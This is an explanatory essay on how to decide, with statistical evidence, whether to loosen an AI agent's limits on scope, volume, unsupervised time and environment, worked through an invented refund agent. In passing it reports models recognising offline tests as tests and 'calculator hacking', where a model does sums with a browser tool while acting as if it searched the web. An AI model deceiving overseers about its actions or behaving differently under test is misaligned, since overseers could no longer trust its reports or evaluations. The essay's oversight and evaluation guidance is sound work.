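# What Evidence Should Justify Giving an AI Agent More Autonomy: Scope, Volume, Time and Environment

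## The four limits on an AI agent and the decision to loosen one

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools or machines to reach a goal, as well as answering questions. Businesses use agents to write code, fill in web forms, update customer records and deal with complaints. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. On six of the business platforms it covered, an agent could start work when an email arrived or a database changed, and finish with no person involved.

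An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's involvement. The people who build and deploy the agent choose this, and they can choose it separately from what the agent is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares this to employment, where someone may be fully capable of a task and still need a manager's approval before doing it. Changing an agent's autonomy means changing one or more of four limits: its scope of action, its volume, its time unsupervised and its environment, though people often describe the choice as a single step from less autonomy to more. A widening is the loosening of one of these limits by a stated amount.

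### A refund agent

Suppose an online retailer has an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and drafts refunds. The retailer's service desk is open eight hours a day, five days a week. All figures in this example are invented.

| Limit | What it constrains | Starting setting | A possible widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of action | The kinds of action the agent may take without asking | Pays refunds of up to $50; a clerk must approve anything larger | Pays refunds of up to $200 |
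| Volume | How much the agent may do in a period | Pays 200 refunds a day | Pays 2,000 refunds a day |
| Time unsupervised | How long the agent may work before a person checks what it has done | 4 working hours | 40 working hours, or one check a week |
| Environment | The setting in which the agent acts | Order database and payment system of the US shop | The Canadian shop's systems as well |

Each row can change independently, and each change exposes the retailer to a different risk. At the starting settings, the agent can pay out at most $10,000 a day. Raising the ceiling to $200 lifts that to $40,000 and makes the largest single mistake four times as big. Raising the number of refunds to 2,000 lifts the daily total to $100,000, but no single mistake can cost more than $50. Checking weekly leaves the daily total at $10,000, but a fault that appears just after one check can run for five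 days and cost $50,000 before anybody looks. Adding the Canadian shop changes none of these sums, provided the 200 refunds now cover both shops. But the agent will face complaints in French and different consumer law, so its good record in the United States may be a poor guide to how it will do in Canada.

Limits on money fall under both scope and volume. The ceiling on one refund belongs to scope because it defines a kind of action, while the total paid in a day belongs to volume. "Refund" can also cover several actions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses a similar shop to illustrate inconsistent behaviour. The agent in that example can confirm that the item was returned, restock it and pay the customer, but on some attempts it only pays. A statement of scope should therefore list each action separately.

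New tools cause the most confusion. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, treats an agent's tools as defining the actions it can take, and its autonomy as depending on how someone has configured the system. On that view, connecting the refund agent to the company's email adds a new kind of action, sending messages. It usually also adds a new environment, since the agent will now read whatever strangers write to it. A reviewer should count these as two separate expansions.

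### Ladders of autonomy

Most published schemes put autonomy on a single scale. One of the clearest, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates every level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the model, the tools and the computer the same throughout.

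1. As an operator, the user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan with the agent and divides the tasks. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can pause the agent or comment, but may have no way to take control directly.
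4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent cannot go on alone, for instance to supply a password or sign off a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

Because nothing else varies, the example is a good argument that the user's role is a design decision and not simply a result of the agent's ability.

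A ladder like this is easy to use. Zheng and colleagues built their own five-rung version, running from "hands on" to "mind off", for reviews that include lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers, and they argue that such reviewers will apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. A ladder also allows rough comparison across a market. Staufer and colleagues placed the agents in their index on the five-role scale and found browser agents at levels 4 and 5 and turn-based chat assistants at levels 1 to 3. They had more difficulty placing individual products. ChatGPT Agent, for example, answers questions at level 1 and acts on websites at level 4 in the same window, so a user may not expect a given request to set off a real transaction.

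The refund agent presents the same difficulty. The clerk is an approver for a $120 refund, while the supervisor who reads the log afterwards is close to an observer for a $30 one. Raising the ceiling to $200 moves some refunds from the first role to the second without creating a new rung. A tenfold rise in volume doesn't change the agent's position on the ladder, and neither does the Canadian shop. Feng and colleagues define autonomy narrowly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without user involvement, and distinguish it from "agency", which depends largely on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has high autonomy and low agency. An agent's position on their ladder is therefore not a full description of what it may do.

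Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, go further and reject levels altogether. They object, among other things, that levels do not reliably form an order, since it is often unclear whether one action belongs higher or lower than another. They also cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon to stop debating how to define levels, because a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and each can divide the work between human and machine differently. The task force objected mainly to using levels to plan technology development, and its objection has less force when a company uses them to sort projects for review.

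The point about order does matter for anyone approving a widening, and it can be put exactly. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats an agent's authority as a set of separately constrained dimensions. Setting A lies within setting B, written A ⪯ B, when A is no more permissive than B in any dimension. It follows that every action allowed under A is also allowed under B. This is a partial order, which means that for some pairs neither setting lies within the other. Take two versions of the refund agent:

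- A pays up to $200 a time, 200 times a day.
- B pays up to $50 a time, 2,000 times a day.

A permits a $150 refund that B forbids, while B permits a 201st refund that A forbids. B is looser if settings are ranked by the most the agent can lose in a day ($100,000 against $40,000), but A is looser if they are ranked by the largest single mistake. A ladder has to put one above the other, which settles which kind of loss matters more without anyone having argued the point. Shajari calls a move from A to B a lateral reconfiguration. It tightens one limit and loosens another, and the loosened limit still needs its own justification.

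Real software shows the same pattern. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tries to score autonomy by reading an agent's source code, which costs less than running the agent and avoids the risk of harm during a test. It scores impact separately from oversight. Impact covers the available actions and the environment, while oversight covers how the software directs the agents, whether a human stays in the loop and how visible the work is. Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. GPT-Academic got the highest rating for actions and environment but always consults its user, whereas AutoTx got middling ratings on both and never consults its user, so neither is simply more autonomous than the other.

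The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.64 overall and 0.65 on the human in the loop, but only 0.30 on actions. Developers can add their own tools outside the framework, which makes it hard to list every possible action from the code. Inspection therefore identified scope of action least reliably, though with only ten applications this is a pilot result. Feng and colleagues also point out that code cannot show how an agent and its user behave together when the system is running. Inspection is a reasonable way to check that the settings in a request match those in the software, but it gives little idea of how well the agent will perform under them.

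### Earlier schemes with several dimensions

Engineers working on unmanned vehicles split autonomy into parts long before language models could use tools. From 2003, a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed the ALFUS framework, which *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes in detail. The framework has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and the system's independence from humans. The group justified using three axes with the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but which no one would call highly autonomous.

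Each axis gets a score built from smaller measures, such as the share of mission time when an operator intervenes. Huang and colleagues allow a weighted average of the three scores but call the result "probably an over-simplified index". Averages can also mislead within an axis. A vehicle with poor perception cannot carry out complex behaviour however well it scores on tactics, so in that case they would use the lower score instead of the mean.

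ALFUS mostly measures what a system can do, whereas the four limits define what it may do, and ALFUS has no axis for volume. Its working group conceded that the axes overlap, because every mission takes place in some environment, but kept them as a guide to what an assessment should cover. The four limits should be treated as a guide too, because a manager can set them separately but the risks they control are not independent.

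The closest match comes from the law of war. In its position of 12 May 2021 on autonomous weapon systems, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to limit the types of target such weapons may strike and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use. Target type corresponds to scope of action, scale to volume, and geographical scope to environment. Duration is close to time unsupervised, but it caps the whole operation rather than the gap between two checks. The ICRC also asks for limits on the situation of use, such as keeping these weapons away from civilians, and for human supervision with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off. It says it wants the limits on duration, area and scale so that humans can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. It also wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and weapons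 that target people, so in its view some uses are unacceptable however tight the other limits are. The ICRC (2026) repeated both the limits and the bans when it called for a new international instrument.

Recent work on software agents is moving in the same direction. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five user roles as one axis and add a second, which runs from reasoning over supplied text to making payments and changing official records in ways that are hard to undo. An agent that scans new legislation all day but can only read is high on the first axis and fairly low on the second. A tool that updates official records, one explicit command at a time, is low on the first and high on the second. They consider both workable in a regulated office, and an agent that is high on both axes the hardest to justify. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*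 (2026), a survey of agent design, separates task length, environment type and level of autonomy because each strains a different part of the system. None of these schemes for software agents gives volume its own axis. This omission matters because a company can raise the number of actions tenfold by editing one line of a configuration file.

### What a request to widen a limit must state

Zheng and colleagues' approval process centres on the question "Is the risk acceptable?" A reviewer can answer it only if the request is specific enough. If the retailer's service manager wants to raise the refund ceiling to $200, for example, the request needs five things.

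- The old limit and the new one. The agent may pay up to $200 without asking, where the ceiling was $50. The 200 refunds a day, the four-hour check and the US systems stay as they are.
- The harm that becomes possible. The agent could pay a wrong refund of as much as $200 and could pay out $40,000 in a day. Customers who learn of the new ceiling may try to exploit it.
- The tolerable harm, meaning the rate or number of harmful outcomes that those responsible agree to accept. Here, at most 1 in 100 refunds above $50 may be wrong, and "wrong" means that a trained clerk would have refused the refund or paid a different sum. At full volume that allows two wrong refunds a day, or $400.
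- The evidence. The agent has been drafting refunds above $50 all along for clerks to approve. The request gives the number of those drafts up to $200, the dates, how many the clerks changed or refused, and which version of the agent wrote them.
- The condition for reversal. The ceiling returns to $50 if the supervisor finds three or more wrong refunds in any 100 above that sum, or if anyone changes the underlying model, its instructions or the payment system.

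The manager should decide how much harm is tolerable before collecting the evidence, since someone who has already seen 3 errors in 100 drafts will be tempted to decide that 3 in 100 is fine. The evidence must also be relevant to the limit being loosened. Clerks' decisions on drafts between $50 and $200 are directly relevant to raising the ceiling, but not to handling complaints in French.

Requests tend to omit the reversal condition or tie it only to errors, but evidence can stop applying before any error occurs. Feng and colleagues propose a third-party autonomy certificate that would become void if the agent's tools or environment changed. Shajari describes a trading agent that its owners approved on the assumption of ordinary market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the evidence for that approval no longer applies, and the agent should lose some of its authority even though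 nobody has altered it. A product recall might have the same effect for the refund agent, because the complaints would suddenly be of a kind that hardly appeared in the drafts the clerks had checked.

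## How many cases are needed, and which cases count

The retailer's request rests on drafts that clerks have already checked. Suppose they checked 250 drafts between $50 and $200 and found no errors. The observed error rate is zero, but an agent that gets 1 refund in 200 wrong would make no errors in 250 drafts more than a quarter of the time. The manager therefore needs the upper bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with the record at a given confidence level (95% unless stated otherwise).

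### The bound after a clean record

Let p be the chance that any one case goes wrong. Assume that p is the same for every case and that one case has no influence on the next. The chance of n clean cases in a row is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% means that if the agent's true error rate were above the bound, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. This is weaker than a 95% probability that the agent is safe.

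When some cases fail, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer drops to 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Cases | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.88% | 2.50% | 4.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% | 0.105% |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. Five failures in 1,000 cases give an observed rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be twice that.

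### Working back from the tolerable harm

The manager has decided that at most 1 in 100 refunds above $50 may be wrong. Setting p to 0.01 and solving for n gives 299 clean drafts, so the 250 are not enough. The requirement rises to 473 drafts if the clerks find one wrong draft, 628 if they find two and 773 if they find three. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on control policies learned by trial and error, gives the equivalent figures for a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence: 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

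A good agent can easily fail a short test. An agent that errs in 0.5% of cases, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 299 drafts and a 46% chance of making three or fewer in 773. A failed test may therefore mean only that the sample was too small, so *AgentAssay* (2026) adds an "inconclusive" verdict to pass and fail. In its worked example, 50 trials put the lower bound on an agent's pass rate at 0.789, below the 0.85 threshold, but don't provide enough evidence to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold too.

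The number of clean cases required rises quickly as the tolerable rate of harm falls. If the agent pays 4,200 refunds a month and the retailer will accept one wrong refund a month, the agent needs about 12,600 clean cases. If the retailer will accept one disclosure of a customer's details to a stranger in 100,000 cases, the agent needs about 300,000 clean cases, which would take nearly six years at 200 per working day.

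The count must also include only cases the agent decided itself. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a test in which an agent keeps some cases and passes the rest to a person. The testers chose the cut-off using one set of cases, kept it fixed, and then ran 375 new cases. Their 95% bound covers only the cases the agent kept, because they assumed the human reviewers' success rate rather than measuring it.

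The assumption that cases are independent often fails too. If 200 of the 299 drafts concern the same faulty kettle, the agent has made much the same decision 200 times, and the record is worth closer to 100 cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption by using a separate probability of failure for runs that follow a failure. The assessor then has to state how likely it is that failures cluster.

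### Failures too rare to count

Engineers who certify flight software faced this arithmetic decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

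Testing still takes too long when programmers repair the software as they go. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs whose error rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trends. For one program the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. This exception may not cover an office agent. A computer can run thousands of old complaints through the agent overnight, but somebody still has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than the run itself.

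The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone before researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but it would be driving among the public, so the evidence would arrive only after the decision to deploy the cars.

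### Prior evidence and near misses

Less severe events are easier to count because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to answer the question for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths. An assessor can infer the rate of a rare harm from the rate of a common one only if the ratio between them is stable, and a change to the system can alter that ratio. For example, a change might reduce the refund agent's arithmetic errors but leave it just as easy to defraud. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reject a similar shortcut for cars, extrapolating from the falling trend in "disengagements" (handovers to the human driver) to make claims about safety. They consider the trend useful only for planning.

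Their own reply to the 275 million miles is that an assessor rarely starts from nothing. In their conservative Bayesian method the assessor states one belief before the road test: a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. With a clean record, this amounts to supposing that the system either just meets the goal or is just worse than the limit p. After n clean cases the confidence that it meets the limit is

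θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence. For the refund agent, with a limit of 1 in 100 and a goal of 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives 76 clean drafts for the confident manager and 517 for the doubtful one.

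Whether the 90% is justified depends almost entirely on where it comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the past record of systems that passed similar checks. The retailer has similar evidence if its payment system refuses any refund larger than the original order. It has nothing comparable for the agent's judgement about whether a parcel went missing, and a good impression of the underlying model isn't a substitute.

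A single death also removes most of this advantage, because a death is far more probable if the cars are slightly worse than the limit than if they are at the goal. In one example with a stricter limit and one death on the record, the method requires 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every rate as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The method also never supports a claim better than ε, however long the clean record.

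A more modest approach is to assess only the next stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with little exposure and uses each failure-free period to support a prediction about a limited period ahead. This approach suits widening an agent's autonomy, which is also a limited step, but the prediction still depends on the prior belief.

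### Stopping at a good moment

The bounds above hold if the manager fixes the number of cases in advance, but in practice people check the record as it grows. Suppose the manager checks after 299, 473, 628 and 773 drafts and approves the new ceiling the first time the number of errors is low enough. An agent whose true error rate is 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing any single check, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four, and more checks would raise that further. The record at approval overstates the agent's reliability because the manager stopped when the record looked good.

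The simplest remedy is to choose one sample size in advance and wait until it is reached before judging the results. Another is to divide the 5% risk of wrongly approving the agent among the planned looks at the results. With four looks at 1.25% each, the manager needs 437 clean drafts at the first look instead of 299.

Sequential tests allow any number of looks, and are easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, draft by draft, that the error rate is below 1%. A clean draft multiplies the money by 1 + 0.01λ, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 + 0.01λ − λ, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true error rate is 1% or more, the game does not favour the gambler, and the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The manager can therefore look after every draft and stop when the money reaches $20. With λ = 1 that takes 302 clean drafts, only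 three more than the fixed test, but one mistake loses 99% of the money and takes about 463 further clean drafts to recover from. With λ = 0.5 it takes 601 clean drafts to reach $20, and about 137 to recover from a mistake.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses bets of this kind, averaged over many values of λ and many starting points, to bound the chance that the next case will show a *kind* of failure nobody has yet seen. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge's descriptions of the failures yielded 538 categories. In repeated samples from these sessions, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is a loose standard for so many sessions. They add that their bound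 ignores how much damage a failure does, so it does not cover failures that are very rare and very damaging.

### Five sources of cases

These counts all assume that the cases resemble the work the agent will do under its new limit. If the mix differs in a known way, the tester can correct for it by weighting the results, though not for a class of case that the tests left out. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting the results for each class by how often that class will occur in service. Suppose the agent made no mistakes in 270 drafts about lost parcels and three in 30 about damaged goods. The raw error rate is 1%, but if damaged goods make up 40% of real complaints, the weighted rate is 4%, and it rests on only the 30 drafts about damaged goods.

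The sources of cases below are listed from the weakest to the strongest evidence of how often an agent will do harm under a looser limit, and roughly from the least to the most dangerous to collect. In shadow operation, the agent decides on real cases as they arrive, but its decisions are only recorded and compared, not carried out.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
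| Offline tests | Whether the agent can do the work, and what it does in rare or dangerous situations | How often errors will occur in service |
| Replay of past cases | Error rates on a real mix of requests | How people and systems would have responded to a different action |
| Shadow operation | Error rates on current cases, with current data | The effects of the agent's actions, and any later steps that depend on them |
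| Live work with prior approval | The effects of actions that a reviewer allowed | What the reviewer missed, and what would happen without one |
| Live work with later audit | Real harm under the limit actually in force | Errors outside the audited sample, and very rare ones |

The order has exceptions. Only an offline test can safely put an agent through a hundred attempted frauds in an afternoon. Shadow operation can also be better evidence of sound decisions than live approval, because in shadow operation the clerk decides without seeing the agent's answer.

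### Offline tests of reliability

Most offline tests report the share of tasks an agent completes in one attempt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out most of what a person needs to know when deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. They borrow four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with twelve metrics.

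The study applied these to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, cancellations and booking changes. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, and also faced five rewordings of the instructions, altered data formats, and tool faults injected with 20% probability.

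- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)², so five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, since the measure is separate from ability. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order.
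- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Most models coped well with tool faults and altered formats. Many did worse when the same instruction came in different words.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Calibration, meaning that tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to tell its own successes from its failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
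- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how badly. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, even as accuracy climbed. This measure excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The consistency result is the most troubling one for the refund agent, because a clerk who approves a draft has seen only one attempt, and the agent might handle the same complaint differently tomorrow.

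The study used one software set-up per benchmark and relied on an AI judge for safety, so the scores may not carry over to another product. The small number of tasks also limits it. If an agent broke no rule on any of 26 tasks, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 11%. Completing 130 different tasks without a violation would lower that bound to 2%, but repeating the same 26 tasks five times would not. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores before an agent leaves the test environment, and stricter ones as its autonomy grows. They note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unsupervised system. Offline tests are also weaker evidence because models often recognise them as tests.

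### Replay, shadow operation and live work

Replay gets closer to real conditions by giving a new model old requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from earlier OpenAI models and had the newer model write the next reply. They then compared its rate of bad behaviour with the rate after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

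For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. Matching the two is harder for agents, because a tool's answer depends on the state of a database or code repository at that moment. Replay can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

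Shadow operation often exposes problems with the data. *The silent trial*, a 2022 study, followed a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants. In development it had scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new patients, with clinicians unable to see its predictions, it scored 0.50, so a hospital that went live on the development score alone would have relied on predictions no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the affected side and the image format all differed from the development data. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

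*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a smaller case, an automatic monitor for a working AI agent. The monitor raised no false alarms on four harmless offline cases, but on its first shadow run it mistook a repeated star-rating field for fabricated text, an error that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it that day, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days. By the formula above, that record is compatible with a false alarm on up to 11% of days. It also doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication, since none came up. Hospitals have used shadow trials for years, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that their methods still vary widely.

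When the agent does live work with prior approval, the retailer also learns the consequences of its decisions, such as whether customers accept the refunds and whether the payments go through. Companies are most likely to have this kind of evidence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of the deployed agents it studied depended mainly on human evaluation, and that 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

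With later audit, nobody reviews a refund before the customer receives it, so the record describes the arrangement the manager is asking about. The supervisor should choose which refunds to audit at random rather than rely on complaints, since customers rarely complain about refunds that are too large. Only audited refunds count towards n. If the supervisor checks 20 of each day's 200 refunds, a sample of 299 takes 15 working days. Refunds that a bank may still dispute should not count until the dispute deadline has passed.

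### Matching the evidence to the step

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) sets out the type of evidence required at each level of autonomy for agents that turn satellite images into maps for rescue teams. The levels are the five user roles defined by Feng and colleagues. An agent that looks up images for an analyst must be able to report when no suitable image exists. One that runs a whole workflow with checkpoints must give the correct answer on several runs in a row when replaying past disasters. An agent whose maps a person only has to approve must already have agreed with analysts in shadow operation, and it must support each claim with evidence that an analyst can re-run.

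| Stage | Cases | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some with no possible answer | Correct on repeated runs; declines when it should |
| Replay | Past emergencies, compared with the maps analysts delivered | Within the service's normal quality tolerance |
| Shadow | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Sustained performance across types of event |
| Supervised | Output enters the usual quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
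| Conditional | Low-consequence parts of the work only | None; the service withdraws permission if performance drifts |

The scheme leaves each emergency service to set the numbers based on how much harm it considers tolerable. It is also untried, and Angelidis and colleagues know of no published replay or shadow study of such an agent. They reviewed twelve benchmark studies, of which one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks and none measured calibration. They conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles. Their case for keeping the replay and shadow stages separate from the benchmark stage is persuasive, because task completion can be a poor measure of correctness. In one of the benchmarks, an agent reported success on 79.7% of tasks while only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct.

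They also argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because a reviewer who doesn't see the uncertainty or the evidence behind a long chain of steps will end up approving the steps without properly checking them.

### What a high agreement rate means

That risk affects the retailer's main evidence, the agreement rate, which is the share of the agent's decisions that a human reviewer endorses. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong and s the share of wrong drafts that the clerks catch. If the clerks never reject a good draft, the agreement rate is 1 − e × s. A rate of 99% could therefore come from an agent that is wrong 1% of the time with clerks who catch every error, or from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time with clerks who catch one error in ten.

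Automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right, lowers s as the record grows longer. Evaluators also design trials to avoid automation bias, a related problem in which a system's answer sways the reviewer. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's output during the trial, so it could not influence them. Neither that trial nor Angelidis and colleagues measured how much attention reviewers lose, so the retailer must measure s itself.

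Agreement can mislead even with attentive reviewers if the decisions used for comparison are faulty. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) tested a small model that had learned from a larger system's decisions about which home-care workers to contact. The two agreed on 803 of 880 cases, and by the larger system's labels the small model seemed no more prone to wrong approvals. One professional scheduler then judged 192 cases blind. The small model had wrongly approved 27.3% of the workers the scheduler would have rejected, against 19.9% for the larger system, a difference the agreement figures had concealed. It also wrongly rejected fewer good candidates, and the scheduler sided with it in 48 of the 77 disagreements, so it was more accurate overall.

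The supervisor can measure s, the share of wrong drafts that the clerks catch, by planting errors. She adds drafts known to be wrong to the clerks' queue, blocks them from being paid, and counts how many the clerks reject. Airport security does the same when it inserts images of weapons into screeners' X-ray views. Suppose the clerks have rejected 10 of 1,000 genuine drafts. If they catch 45 of 50 planted errors, s is about 0.9 and the agent probably got about 11 of the genuine drafts wrong. If they catch only 5 of 50, the likely number is about 100, and the manager should refuse the new ceiling.

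The bound for a clean record also applies to the clerks. If they catch all 59 of 59 planted errors, their catch rate is at least 95% with 95% confidence. Because they might still miss 5% of errors, the agent needs 314 clean drafts instead of 299. Since either bound could be wrong, the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence.

The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. A clerk can spot a $2,000 refund for a $20 toaster at a glance, but has to check the order history to catch a plausible refund on an order that the shop has already refunded. The best source is the agent's past mistakes, with the names and amounts changed. Clerks should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. Knowing this probably makes them more careful, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

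## Widening the scope of action

Suppose the clerks check 314 drafts between $50 and $200, find no errors, and catch all 59 planted mistakes. The retailer now has good evidence that the agent decides these refunds correctly. But when a clerk approves a refund above $50, the clerk also confirms that the parcel has come back, returns the item to stock, releases the payment and emails the customer. The agent already pays refunds of up to $50, but it has never confirmed a return or restocked an item, because the retailer lets those customers keep the goods. The checked drafts don't show whether the agent can do either of these correctly.

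### Listing and sorting the new actions

The manager should start by listing every new action the agent could take, then ask whether the retailer can undo each one, how much harm a single mistake could do at worst, and how easily somebody can tell that the action was a mistake.

For the first question, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer five classes, each with a default policy.

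- R0, no effect: the agent may act freely.
- R1, restorable: the exact earlier state can be put back. The agent may act and then notify someone.
- R2, compensable: a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost. The agent must ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent must ask each time.
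- R4, irreversible: this includes any disclosure to outsiders. The agent never acts on its own.

For the refund agent, the list might look like this.

| Action | Class | Worst single outcome | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the return | R1 | The shop refunds goods it never got back | Compare with the warehouse scan |
| Restock the item | R1 until it sells, then R3 or R4 | A faulty kettle injures the next buyer | Somebody has to inspect the item |
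| Pay the original card | R3 | $200 lost | Compare with the order |
| Pay a different account | R3 or R4 | $200 goes to a thief and the customer is still unpaid | Hard, because the shop can't see who owns the account |
| Email the customer | R4 | One customer's details reach another | Read the email |

Restocking has the worst outcome and is among the hardest steps to check, although payment looks more dangerous. The manager can leave restocking with the warehouse staff.

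People will disagree about the classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real tools with AI help, and one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it, so a request should state its assumptions on both points.

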